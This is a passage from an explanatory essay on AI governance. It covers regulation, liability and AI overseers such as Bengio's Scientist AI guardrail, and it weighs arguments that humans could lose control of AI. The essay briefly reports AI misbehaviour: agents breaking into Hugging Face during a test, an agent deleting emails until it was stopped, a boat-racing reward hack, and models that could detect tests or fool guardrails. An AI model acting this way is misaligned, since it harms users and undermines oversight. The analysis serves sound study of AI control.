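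The power over training and internal use is the plan's biggest departure from ordinary product regulation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered them. The thresholds are the least developed part, because somebody would have to measure capability and safety well enough to tell whether safety had kept up with capability. In a letter of 29 November, the UK's AI Security Institute told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Lawmakers therefore have no proven method to require, but they can order companies to test, wait or stop.

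Burnham wants an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It has four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
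- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

These are aims, and companies could claim to meet most of them today. Much depends on the standards that the AI Security Institute plans to publish for discussion before the next G20 meeting. The G20 cannot make law, so each member would still have to legislate, but it has an advantage over a US statute because China is a member.

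UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the broadest proposal. On 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported that month. The UN gives a voice to countries that have no frontier AI company but share the risk, which partly addresses the problem of borders. But many UN members do not hold free elections, and a secretary-general cannot compel countries to act. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the work of persuading them.

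Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, is more concerned with how to write a law that works (*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, 2026). In the US, Congress usually passes a vague statute and lets an independent agency of experts interpret it. She thinks industry capture and slow procedure had already weakened this method before the Supreme Court let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies and told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law.

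Kornbluh would put specific duties in the statute. Developers would have to prove that a model meets safety standards, as drug makers do, and independent testers would verify it. Government experts would write the technical standards by a fixed date, and if they missed it, a default rule would take effect. Congress used this approach for hazardous waste in 1984, when it barred companies from putting the waste in landfills if the Environmental Protection Agency failed to set treatment standards in time. This gave companies that would normally gain from delay a reason to want the agency to finish. A default for AI would be harder to write, since Congress would have to choose it without knowing what models would be able to do when it took effect.

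Several members of Congress have drafted bills along these lines. Kornbluh reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want to require by law that the biggest developers maintain a reliable way to shut down their strongest models. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban recursive self-improvement outright. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were also poorly received outside Anthropic.

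### Would liability be enough?

Bessent's alternative is to hold AI companies responsible for the harm they do. He told CNBC in September that the government would not give them a "liability shield". He said it would be good business for them to warn of extinction and then have the government take over responsibility. Trump has said the government already has "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over them.

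A good argument for liability is that companies have a reason to prevent damage they must pay for, and they know their own systems better than any regulator does. Liability lets them choose the cheapest precaution that works and change it when the technology changes. Courts also judge harm that has already happened, so they do not have to guess which dangers are real. In the table above, liability has the same effect as a fine.

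Supporters of rules reply that the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst harms. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Its managers may therefore treat a disaster that causes damages of ten times the company's worth as no worse than one that would just bankrupt it.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that, according to experts who spoke to Bloomberg, US law may also fail to cover agents that act on their own. Someone suing for negligence usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable, which is difficult when an agent does something nobody told it to do. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects disputes over who pays.

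Some critics of liability want to repair it instead of replacing it. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to the law. In a 2024 paper, Gabriel Weil suggested letting courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that companies pay for the risk while they still can. Kornbluh would combine liability with safety rules by letting courts treat a breach of the rules as evidence of negligence. That would make lawsuits easier to win and give companies a clearer idea of what reasonable care means.

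### Who would write the rules?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). In September he had told CBS News that worry about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had helped to start that worry (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

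The capture objection deserves to be taken seriously even if there is no plot. Large companies can pay for auditors and lawyers and wait out long delays more easily than small ones, so rules that look like a burden can protect them from competition. Limiting how fast everyone can develop AI may also help whoever is ahead. Karpf, who supports regulation, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it down.

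Amodei's plan would spare small companies because it applies only at or near the frontier. This is a partial answer, since a challenger would come under the rules just as it became a serious rival. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, gives a better answer, which is that the country needs rules but Anthropic and OpenAI should not write them. Kornbluh's proposals show how Congress might manage that. Specific duties would leave an agency captured by industry less to interpret, separate funding would make it harder to defund, and citizens and state attorneys general could sue when it failed to act. Lobbyists would then concentrate on Congress, though more of the argument there happens in public.

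If the government makes no rules, AI companies decide for themselves how much safety is enough. The objection that companies could capture the regulator defeats the case for rules only if a captured regulator would do more harm than leaving those decisions to the companies.

### Is it too early?

Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known statement of this objection at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and he complained about the legal costs European rules impose on small companies. A rule that slows AI also delays its benefits. Amodei, who supports such rules, illustrates the harm of delay with the death of his father from a disease that became curable a few years later. Vance also wants the United States to stay ahead of its rivals, and a rule that binds only American companies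 gives Chinese ones time to catch up.

Supporters of rules answer that much has changed since Vance spoke in early 2025, when a rogue agent breaking into another company was a hypothetical danger. They add that legislatures are slow, so a government that waits for a disaster will act long after it. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. But legislatures are also slow to repeal bad rules, so their slowness alone does not settle whether they should act before a disaster.

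On China, Amodei would combine domestic rules with strict controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment and better protection against model theft. By his estimate, US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a 90-day wait would still use up a quarter to half of that lead if it delayed the next model by the full 90 days. Whether this is too much depends on how likely a disaster is without the wait, which the two sides estimate very differently.

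### When the government itself may misuse AI

The arguments so far rely on the government to guard against careless companies, but it is also a customer, with an army and police forces that want to use AI. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

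Courts have disagreed about these designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the appeals ruling still stood, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

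The legitimacy argument can support either side. Nobody elected Anthropic, so it is odd for a company to decide what a democratic country's armed forces may do. But Americans did not vote for mass surveillance of themselves, and when a company objected to it, officials targeted that company using a power meant to protect supplies. Opponents of regulation can point out that a government that could also block the training of a model would have much more leverage over any company that refused its demands.

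Amodei is asking for this power while his company fights the same government in court. He proposes a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Supporters of rules can add that the dispute arose because Congress had not settled the question. A statute could have forbidden the surveillance whichever company supplied the model, and Anthropic would not have had to negotiate over it in a contract. This argument depends on courts and legislators being willing to restrain the executive. If they are not, new powers over AI companies may well make the misuse of AI more likely.

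### What the public wants

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, and most want rules. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither question was about regulation.

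In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer such rules. Because respondents had to weigh rules against speed, this result is more informative than a poll that merely asks whether people favour regulation. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by oliritchie, reports that support for regulation in Britain has reached 89% in some polls, but a figure that high usually means the question was easy to agree with.

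The support crosses the usual political lines. In March 2026, a coalition that included the conservative Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups published principles for keeping humans in charge of AI, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

These numbers strengthen the legitimacy argument, since elected governments that do nothing are ignoring what most of their voters say they want. But they aren't evidence that a 60-day wait would prevent an accident, or that an agency could tell a safe model from a dangerous one. In a survey that Pew published in April 2025, 62% of US adults had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, though 58% were more concerned that it would not go far enough than that it would go too far.

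## The case for using AI to help govern AI

Somebody has to enforce the rules that governments and companies set for AI, and AI systems now do more than people can check. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents around the clock, and each takes one action a minute, such as running a command or sending a message. Together they take 1.44 million actions a day. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 960 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need 1,500 reviewers to check everything.

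The company could check a random sample instead, which works well for common errors. But if only one action that day is dangerous, a single reviewer has a 1 in 1,500 chance of seeing it. If an AI overseer read every action and flagged the 960 most suspicious, the same reviewer could check them all, but would catch the dangerous action only if it was among them.

Alan Shark makes this capacity argument to public officials in *AI auditing AI*. He says AI auditors can review millions of outputs and flag problems as they arise without getting tired. Some financial firms already use AI to double-check their fraud-detection models. Shark still wants people to define the standards and interpret the results, because otherwise it is unclear who audits the AI auditors.

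### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Writers on AI oversight often support the capacity argument with a law that W. Ross Ashby set out in a 1956 textbook on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. A regulator, in Ashby's sense, is anything that acts to keep an important quantity within bounds despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Variety is the number of different states something can be in.

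Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the reasoning. If a regulator responds in the same way to two different disturbances, it gets two different results, and at most one of them can be the intended one. To block every disturbance completely, it therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. As a formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs, as insulation does in a house. V(E) is the variety left in the outcome. The formula uses subtraction because its terms are logarithms. With plain counts, you divide instead, so 12 disturbances, three responses and no buffering leave at least four different outcomes. Buffering that halves the variety would lower that minimum to two.

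*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies Ashby's law to audits. It concludes that a one-time audit is the wrong kind of instrument if it is the only oversight, because a fleet of agents that choose their own paths keeps producing new behaviour after the audit ends. The paper calls this an application of the law and not a proof, which is right because nobody has counted the disturbances that such a fleet can cause.

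The law does not require the regulator to be an AI system. According to *The CASE Framework* (2026), the management theorist Stafford Beer satisfied it in organisations by amplifying the regulator's variety or reducing the variety of what it regulates. AI overseers amplify the regulator's variety, while sandboxes and least privilege reduce the agent's, since an agent that cannot delete emails creates fewer problems for the regulator to respond to.

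Ashby's law also doesn't apply to an off switch. Ashby assumed that the same response to different disturbances gives different results, but switching an agent off stops it whatever it was doing wrong. People therefore don't need a separate response to each kind of misbehaviour. They do need to know when to use the switch, and they lose the agent's work each time they use it.

Having enough responses also doesn't guarantee giving the right one. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only what it will do counts towards control. The response must also come in time. Summer Yue was able to stop OpenClaw from deleting her emails by killing every process on her computer, but it kept deleting them until she reached the computer.

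*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) uses related results to identify what an AI judge needs. Ashby proved that a regulator that senses only the outcome, not the disturbance behind it, can regulate only partially at best. This limit applies to an AI judge that sees only an agent's final answer. Ashby and Roger Conant later argued that an optimal regulator must contain a model of the system it regulates, so an overseer that does not understand an agent will regulate it badly. The regulator's goals must also come from outside it, so even if AI adds capacity, people still have to decide what it should protect.

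### Three reasons that AI can help

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, makes a broader case in *Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance*. He does not know how much AI can help, but is confident that the answer is "more than zero".

Brundage's first reason is that AI already helps with safety and security. AI systems spot flaws in other systems' reasoning, give feedback to models during training and watch for misuse. Many companies use AI for training feedback and misuse monitoring every day on a large scale. OpenAI's security teams used ChatGPT to sort, translate and summarise material from hostile accounts while investigating several disinformation campaigns. Brundage could also cite a documented case of a language model helping to find a vulnerability in real code, and such help is now routine.

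He sees nothing special about safety and security, so he expects AI to help with other parts of governance too. This is plausible, but in most of his examples a person can check the result. A programmer can confirm that a vulnerability is real, and a Russian speaker can check a translation. It is much harder to check whether an AI system has proposed a fair rule.

Brundage's second reason is that training a model costs more than running it. By the time a company has trained a new model, it can run a huge number of copies of older ones, so "old AIs can gang up on new AIs". The copies could search the new model's behaviour for the smallest sign of danger. A company could also run one old model on the same question thousands or millions of times, or train a specialist system only to detect deception, which might do so better than a more capable general model.

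Brundage concedes that the cost gap also makes an unsafe model cheap to copy once someone has trained it. The older models help only if a sizable share of the world's computing power goes to overseeing AI rather than to uses such as homework help and advertising. They also have to be good enough at the task, because running more copies doesn't help if they all miss the same trick.

Finally, AI could help people make better decisions. Brundage imagines two countries whose negotiations have stalled. Each gives confidential information to a mediator AI, which suggests the best compromise under criteria both have accepted, without revealing either side's secrets. Both would need to be extremely sure that the mediator worked as claimed, and each could use its own AI systems to examine it first. Advisor systems could help committees avoid groupthink, and simulations could show officials how an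 unfamiliar situation might unfold. Brundage calls these uses quite speculative, because nobody was treating them as urgent when he wrote.

He also rejects the slogan that good people with AI will always beat bad people with AI. If AI makes biological weapons easier to create, designing better vaccines won't help unless people can distribute them fast enough to stop an outbreak. Ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light would still be essential.

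### Regulatory markets

Somebody has to build and pay for AI overseers that serve the public. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose making this a profitable business.

Hadfield and Clark think current regulation has a technical deficit and a democratic one. The technical deficit is that legislators and officials do not understand AI systems well enough to write precise requirements. Governments therefore leave the details to standards bodies, whose committees consist mainly of industry experts. This creates a democratic deficit, because questions such as what counts as discrimination should not be left to engineers alone. The public also cannot easily read the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that the International Organization for Standardization had produced,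 under a licence that forbade sharing them.

Their proposed market works as follows:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits, develop methods for achieving those outcomes. The government evaluates the methods and licenses the regulators whose methods work.
3. The law requires each AI company to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The company can choose which one, and can switch.
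4. The regulator sets requirements for its customers, checks that they comply and penalises them if they don't.
5. The government measures the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

A regulator of self-driving cars might demand the data the cars produce and use machine learning to detect driving that makes accidents too likely. The regulator could then require the company to assess the risk, or could even modify the cars' algorithms itself. The government could judge each regulator by the number of accidents among its customers, without having to understand any of this software.

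All the regulators must achieve the required outcomes, so they compete on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract money and engineers to oversight technology, including AI tools. They doubt the public sector would build this technology. The government would also watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

The design is most convincing where the government can measure the outcome. Car accidents are common enough that a careless regulator would soon have a worse record than a careful one. If the required outcome is that no AI system causes a catastrophe, both regulators have perfect records until a catastrophe happens. The government would then have to judge them by their methods, which requires the technical knowledge it lacks.

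Few companies work at the frontier, and Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition is also hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI. They warn that private regulators might help their customers cheat, and that governments might neglect to supervise the regulators. Credit rating agencies failed in this way before the 2008 financial crisis, when they had no formal government oversight and were not liable for their errors.

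American politicians have taken up a version of the idea that calls the private regulators independent verification organisations. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The largest frontier developers would have to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. OpenAI supports the audit requirement (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

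The states have chosen weaker versions. Connecticut has created a pilot in which officials may approve up to five verifiers. Participation is voluntary for companies, and certification would help them in court but not fully protect them from liability. Virginia ordered a study, with the report due by 1 November 2026 under the Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426*. A California bill to shield certified developers from liability failed. A voluntary scheme lets the most careless company stay out, which Hadfield and Clark's compulsory version would not allow.

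*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the government can't just run the safety tests itself because they don't exist yet. That is a good reason to pay people to invent them, but it also means that the first licensed verifiers would use unproven methods to certify models.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, so a strict verifier could lose business. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. Hadfield and Clark would rely on the threat of a verifier losing its licence, and on competitors with a reason to expose a lax rival. For ordinary accidents, insurance looks like the better incentive, but an insurer, like an AI company, cannot lose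 more than it owns, so controlling the largest risks would still require a government willing to revoke licences.

### Scientist AI

A market might pay for AI overseers, but an overseer could have the same faults as the systems it monitors. Yoshua Bengio wants to build one with no goals of its own. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 he was "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals.

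*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger to the way companies train today's models. A model first learns to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives from it, such as self-preservation. Its trainers then reward answers that people approve of, which can teach it to influence people instead of informing them. Scientist AI is meant to avoid both problems by only predicting what is true.

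The design has three stages. In the first, software labels the training data so that the system does not confuse claims with facts. If a blogger writes that a vaccine is dangerous, the software labels this as the blogger's claim and leaves open whether the vaccine is dangerous. Direct measurements and mathematical proofs count as facts.

In the second stage, developers train a predictor to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given all the evidence. The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining starting beliefs with the data. The developers never reward the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer, a property they call consequence-invariance. A predictor might learn that forecasting a bank run can cause one, but its training doesn't reward it for causing one.

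The third stage is the guardrail. Before another system's action goes ahead, the predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm with the action and without it. The guardrail compares the two as log-odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). It blocks the action if

log-odds of harm with the action − log-odds of harm without it > α,

where α is a threshold that people choose. Suppose an agent wants to install a program on a hospital's network, and the predictor estimates that this would raise the chance of an outage from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The odds rise about 101-fold, a difference of 4.6 in natural logarithms. If people have set α at 2.3, which allows the odds to rise tenfold, the guardrail blocks the installation.

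The threshold is hard to choose because the rule measures relative change in the odds. An action that raised the chance of an outage from 10% to 40% would pass with the same α, because the odds would rise only sixfold. People would have to decide which harms to ask about and choose α with the starting risk in mind.

Bengio and colleagues also prove that training has at most a C × R chance of producing a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even with the guardrail in place. R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

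The paper argues that R should be tiny because a serious plot would need many false safety judgements that all fit together, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. It argues that C should be small because nothing in the training rewards such a plot. These arguments are reasonable, but neither number has been measured, and the limit is only as reliable as those numbers. The paper also specifies what the labelling software must do but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it.

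The guarantee leaves out much of what a guardrail would face. It covers hidden goals in the predictor but not mistakes, so an honest predictor could still let through a very capable agent's harmful plan if it did not recognise the harm. The proof also excludes queries designed to fool the predictor, which an agent trying to get past the guardrail would have every reason to produce. Still, an overseer without a hidden goal of helping the agent would be a real improvement over one that might have such a goal.

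LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise describes the safety case as resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding for this work, according to LawZero (2026). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Until then, nobody can measure how many harmful actions the guardrail stops, or how many harmless ones it stops too.

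### What people may delegate

Both designs leave people to choose the outcomes and thresholds, and they may want AI's help with that too. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), Nicholas Caputo, a researcher at Oxford, looks for guidance in administrative law, the law that governs public agencies. Legislatures create agencies that know more than legislators do and may drift from the purpose they were given, and courts review agency decisions that judges could not have made themselves. Caputo thinks people who delegate to AI face much the same problem.

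One of Caputo's examples is an AI company deciding when a model needs a comprehensive risk evaluation. The company wastes its testers' time if the threshold for testing is too low, but a dangerous model may go untested if it is too high. Choosing well requires knowledge of the model and of risks from biology to cybersecurity, so Caputo thinks it could be reasonable to delegate some of the work to AI.

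The company would first have to give the AI system a guiding principle, just as Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power to an agency. An instruction to keep the public safe would be too vague. The company might instead tell the system to propose tests early enough to catch any model that gives a novice substantial new help with biological weapons, and to choose the earlier test when in doubt. People could then judge the system's proposal against that instruction.

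Some matters should stay with people. US courts require Congress to be extremely explicit when it delegates questions of great importance. Caputo suggests that people, or AI systems under close human instruction, should design critical risk thresholds and the rules for autonomous AI in the military. In the example, the AI system may work out when to test, but people should decide how much risk of a mass killing is acceptable. These decisions are hard to separate in practice, because a company that tests later is also accepting more risk.

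Next, the AI system would propose a threshold and give its reasons. It might recommend a new evaluation whenever a model's score on questions about laboratory work rises by five points, and cite the studies behind that number. Courts often cannot tell whether an agency made the best decision, but they can check whether it considered all the evidence and explained its decision. The agency must also give its true reasons, not a justification made up afterwards.

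However, an AI system's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Bengio and colleagues discuss this as part of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it actually believes. In their design, the system's stated reasons feed into its prediction, and training penalises reasons that do not fit together. They admit this is only a partial solution because a model might hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

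Caputo is more hopeful because researchers can inspect a model's internal workings and read its step-by-step reasoning, which he thinks could eventually offer a better guarantee than people get from human officials. Reviewers can also rerun a model, which they cannot do with an official. They could remove the studies it cited and check whether it still proposes five points. If it does, those studies were probably not the reason for its proposal. This test is useful even if nobody knows what the model believes, though a model that detected the test could adjust its answer accordingly.

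Before finalizing a rule, US agencies usually have to announce the proposal and take comments from the people it would affect, who often know things the agency does not. Caputo would require AI systems to take such comments into account and respond to them. For example, a biologist might point out that the laboratory questions leave out the hardest step in making a weapon. An accountable person would then accept or reject the threshold, and later reviewers could check whether everyone had followed the procedure.

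These steps are partly meant to answer a second objection, that delegation weakens the legitimacy of a decision even when it improves the decision. People who live under a rule may reasonably want it to be made by other people, whom they can remove from office. Caputo takes this worry seriously, but replies that democracies already accept rules from unelected experts, because elected legislators gave those experts a limited task and courts can overrule them.

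The reply works only if the person who signs could realistically have said no. A manager who approves all 50 of the AI-written proposals they receive each week adds no judgement. People also disagree about how much independence experts should have. Caputo describes the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling against judicial deference to agencies as a decision that they had too much autonomy and too little oversight.

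Caputo's example is also set inside a company, where the person who signs off is accountable to executives and shareholders. His procedure might produce a better threshold there, but the public would have no say unless a law required the company to publish the proposal and allowed a public agency to reject it.

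## The case that humans will lose control of AI, or should hand it over

Some people who think AI will escape human control want to stop companies from building it. Others think people should eventually hand some decisions to AI, because a sufficiently advanced system would make better ones. Both groups expect AI to become far more capable than people, an idea that Narayanan and Kapoor consider incoherent.

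The warnings about losing control rest on separate arguments, so refuting one does not refute the others. One argument is about how companies make AI, another is mathematical, and another is about governments that stop needing their citizens.

### Grown by training

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told a Berkeley conference in October 2025 that AI is a "real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". In the speech, published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), he recalls that as a child he saw frightening shapes in his dark bedroom, turned on the light and found a pile of clothes on a chair. He says that when people turn on the light to look at AI, they find that the creature is real.

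By this metaphor, Clark means that AI is more like something grown than something made. An engineer who designs a car chooses every part and knows what it is for, but a company that trains a model sets up the starting conditions and then has software adjust billions of numbers until the model's output scores well. Nobody chooses those numbers one by one, and nobody can work out from them everything the model will do in a new situation.

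Clark's example is a program that he and Dario Amodei described in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. They had trained it to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score. The program found a spot where its boat could hit the same high-scoring barrel again and again, crashing into walls and catching fire on the way, and it never finished the race. Clark thinks a language model has the same problem when its trainers reward it for something that only correlates with being helpful. He says his argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. He is scared because something complicated happens inside them that their makers can neither fully explain nor predict.

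Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, start from the same premise and go much further. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training selects for behaviour but leaves open which goals produce it. Evolution "trained" people to seek energy-rich food, yet people invented sweeteners with no calories. A model that learns to be helpful may likewise end up with goals that match helpfulness only under the conditions of its training. They think very few such goals would leave room for people if a superintelligent system pursued them. They also think humanity would get only one attempt, because a failure would leave no survivors to learn from it.

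Elena Simperl, a computer scientist at King's College London, responded to Clark's speech in an article in The Stack. She said AI is "very impressive software" that follows programmed instructions, and treating it as a person leads to misplaced trust. Her warning about trust is sensible, but her description misses Clark's point, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training rather than from the instructions programmers write to do the arithmetic.

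A better answer to Clark is that people control many things they grow but cannot predict in detail. A brewer doesn't know what any one yeast cell will do, but controls the fermentation through the temperature and the vat. A company can likewise put limits around a model without understanding what is inside it. But unlike yeast, AI agents can look for gaps in those limits, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face found some.

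The comparison with evolution also has a weakness, since evolution never checked its products against a specification, while developers test and retrain a model many times before they release it. If dangerous goals appear while systems are still weak, as Kapoor and Narayanan's continuity hypothesis predicts, people will have many chances to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect tests on a weak system to reveal little about a strong one, which has options the weak one never had. The boat and sweetener examples don't settle this disagreement, because they show only that training can go wrong. Unpredictable goals are also less certain to be deadly than the book's title suggests, because a system's goals might be modest and easy to satisfy. But a system with many goals would still have reason to keep acquiring resources if more resources always helped with even one of them.

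People who accept the same premise want very different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt, while Clark, who is optimistic that people can align AI, asks for transparency. He told his audience that the public should force companies to share economic data if it is worried about jobs, and to publish details about misalignment if it is worried about that. He also wants companies to listen to labour groups and religious leaders before they settle on a policy.

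### The proof from the halting problem

A more radical claim is that control is impossible in principle, however well companies train their models. The best-known argument for it starts from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input.

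To see why, suppose a perfect checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the checker predicts it will finish, and finishes if the checker predicts it will run forever. Either way, the checker is wrong about this program, so it is not perfect.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this to safety. They suppose that there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always gives a correct answer to the question of whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D. They then construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and any input I and does two things:

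1. It runs T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. When that is finished, it harms people.

The first step is harmless because T is isolated. HaltHarm therefore harms people if the first step finishes, and otherwise it never gets to the second. So anybody who wanted to know whether T halts on I could ask whether HaltHarm is harmful:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T halts on I.

A perfect harm checker would thus solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so there is no perfect harm checker.

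To extend this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and could harm people. They define containment as stopping the machine when there is reason to predict that it will harm people and letting it run otherwise, and no algorithm can do this in every case.

The proof is valid, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that the theorem concerns a procedure that works for every possible program, while engineers only need to know about the program they are working on. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to check. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. An argument like the one about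 harm would also show that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever delete a user's files, but this doesn't stop people from using computers.

CSER adds that developers could build a very capable system that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues partly anticipated this. They say that formal verification works only for highly restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change would have to take in the state of the whole world. This is a serious difficulty in practice, because today's agents write and run new code as part of their ordinary work, and a company that forbade it would give up much of what it sells. But it is not a proof of impossibility, and engineers may find ways to reduce the difficulty.

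The theorem also leaves room for a cautious checker. It rules out a checker that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A cautious checker could approve only programs it can prove safe. It would never approve a harmful program, although it would block many harmless ones. An off switch doesn't require anyone to predict what a program will do. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves say that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that can be as small as one likes but never zero. People accept a small risk of error from bridges and aircraft. They might reasonably refuse one if the error could kill everybody, but the mathematics doesn't determine how small the risk would be.

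In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, uses arguments from many fields to make the broader claim that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He concludes that isolating a powerful system is unlikely to work. He also notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs, so his case does not depend on theirs.

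Part of Yampolskiy's case is that control and safety conflict. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway, which may kill the passenger. Under implicit control, it pulls over when it is safe. An aligned car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to a gym, because it has judged that exercise would do them good. This protects the passenger but ignores their wishes. Yampolskiy thinks none of the four gives people both full control and safety.

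The example shows that control is a matter of degree, which is not enough to support Yampolskiy's conclusion. A passenger whose car pulls over at the first safe place has lost very little control. People can still set limits on such a car, stop it and correct it. His argument is stronger for systems that know much more than their users, because the users cannot tell whether a delay is for safety or some other reason.

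If Yampolskiy is right, no amount of testing will make superintelligence safe, and companies should build narrow systems for particular jobs instead. But the theorem supports only a weaker conclusion, which would favour a law requiring developers to prove specific facts about specific systems, for example that an agent has no way to send data outside a hospital. Regulators could also prefer designs that make such proofs easier.

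### Governments that no longer need people

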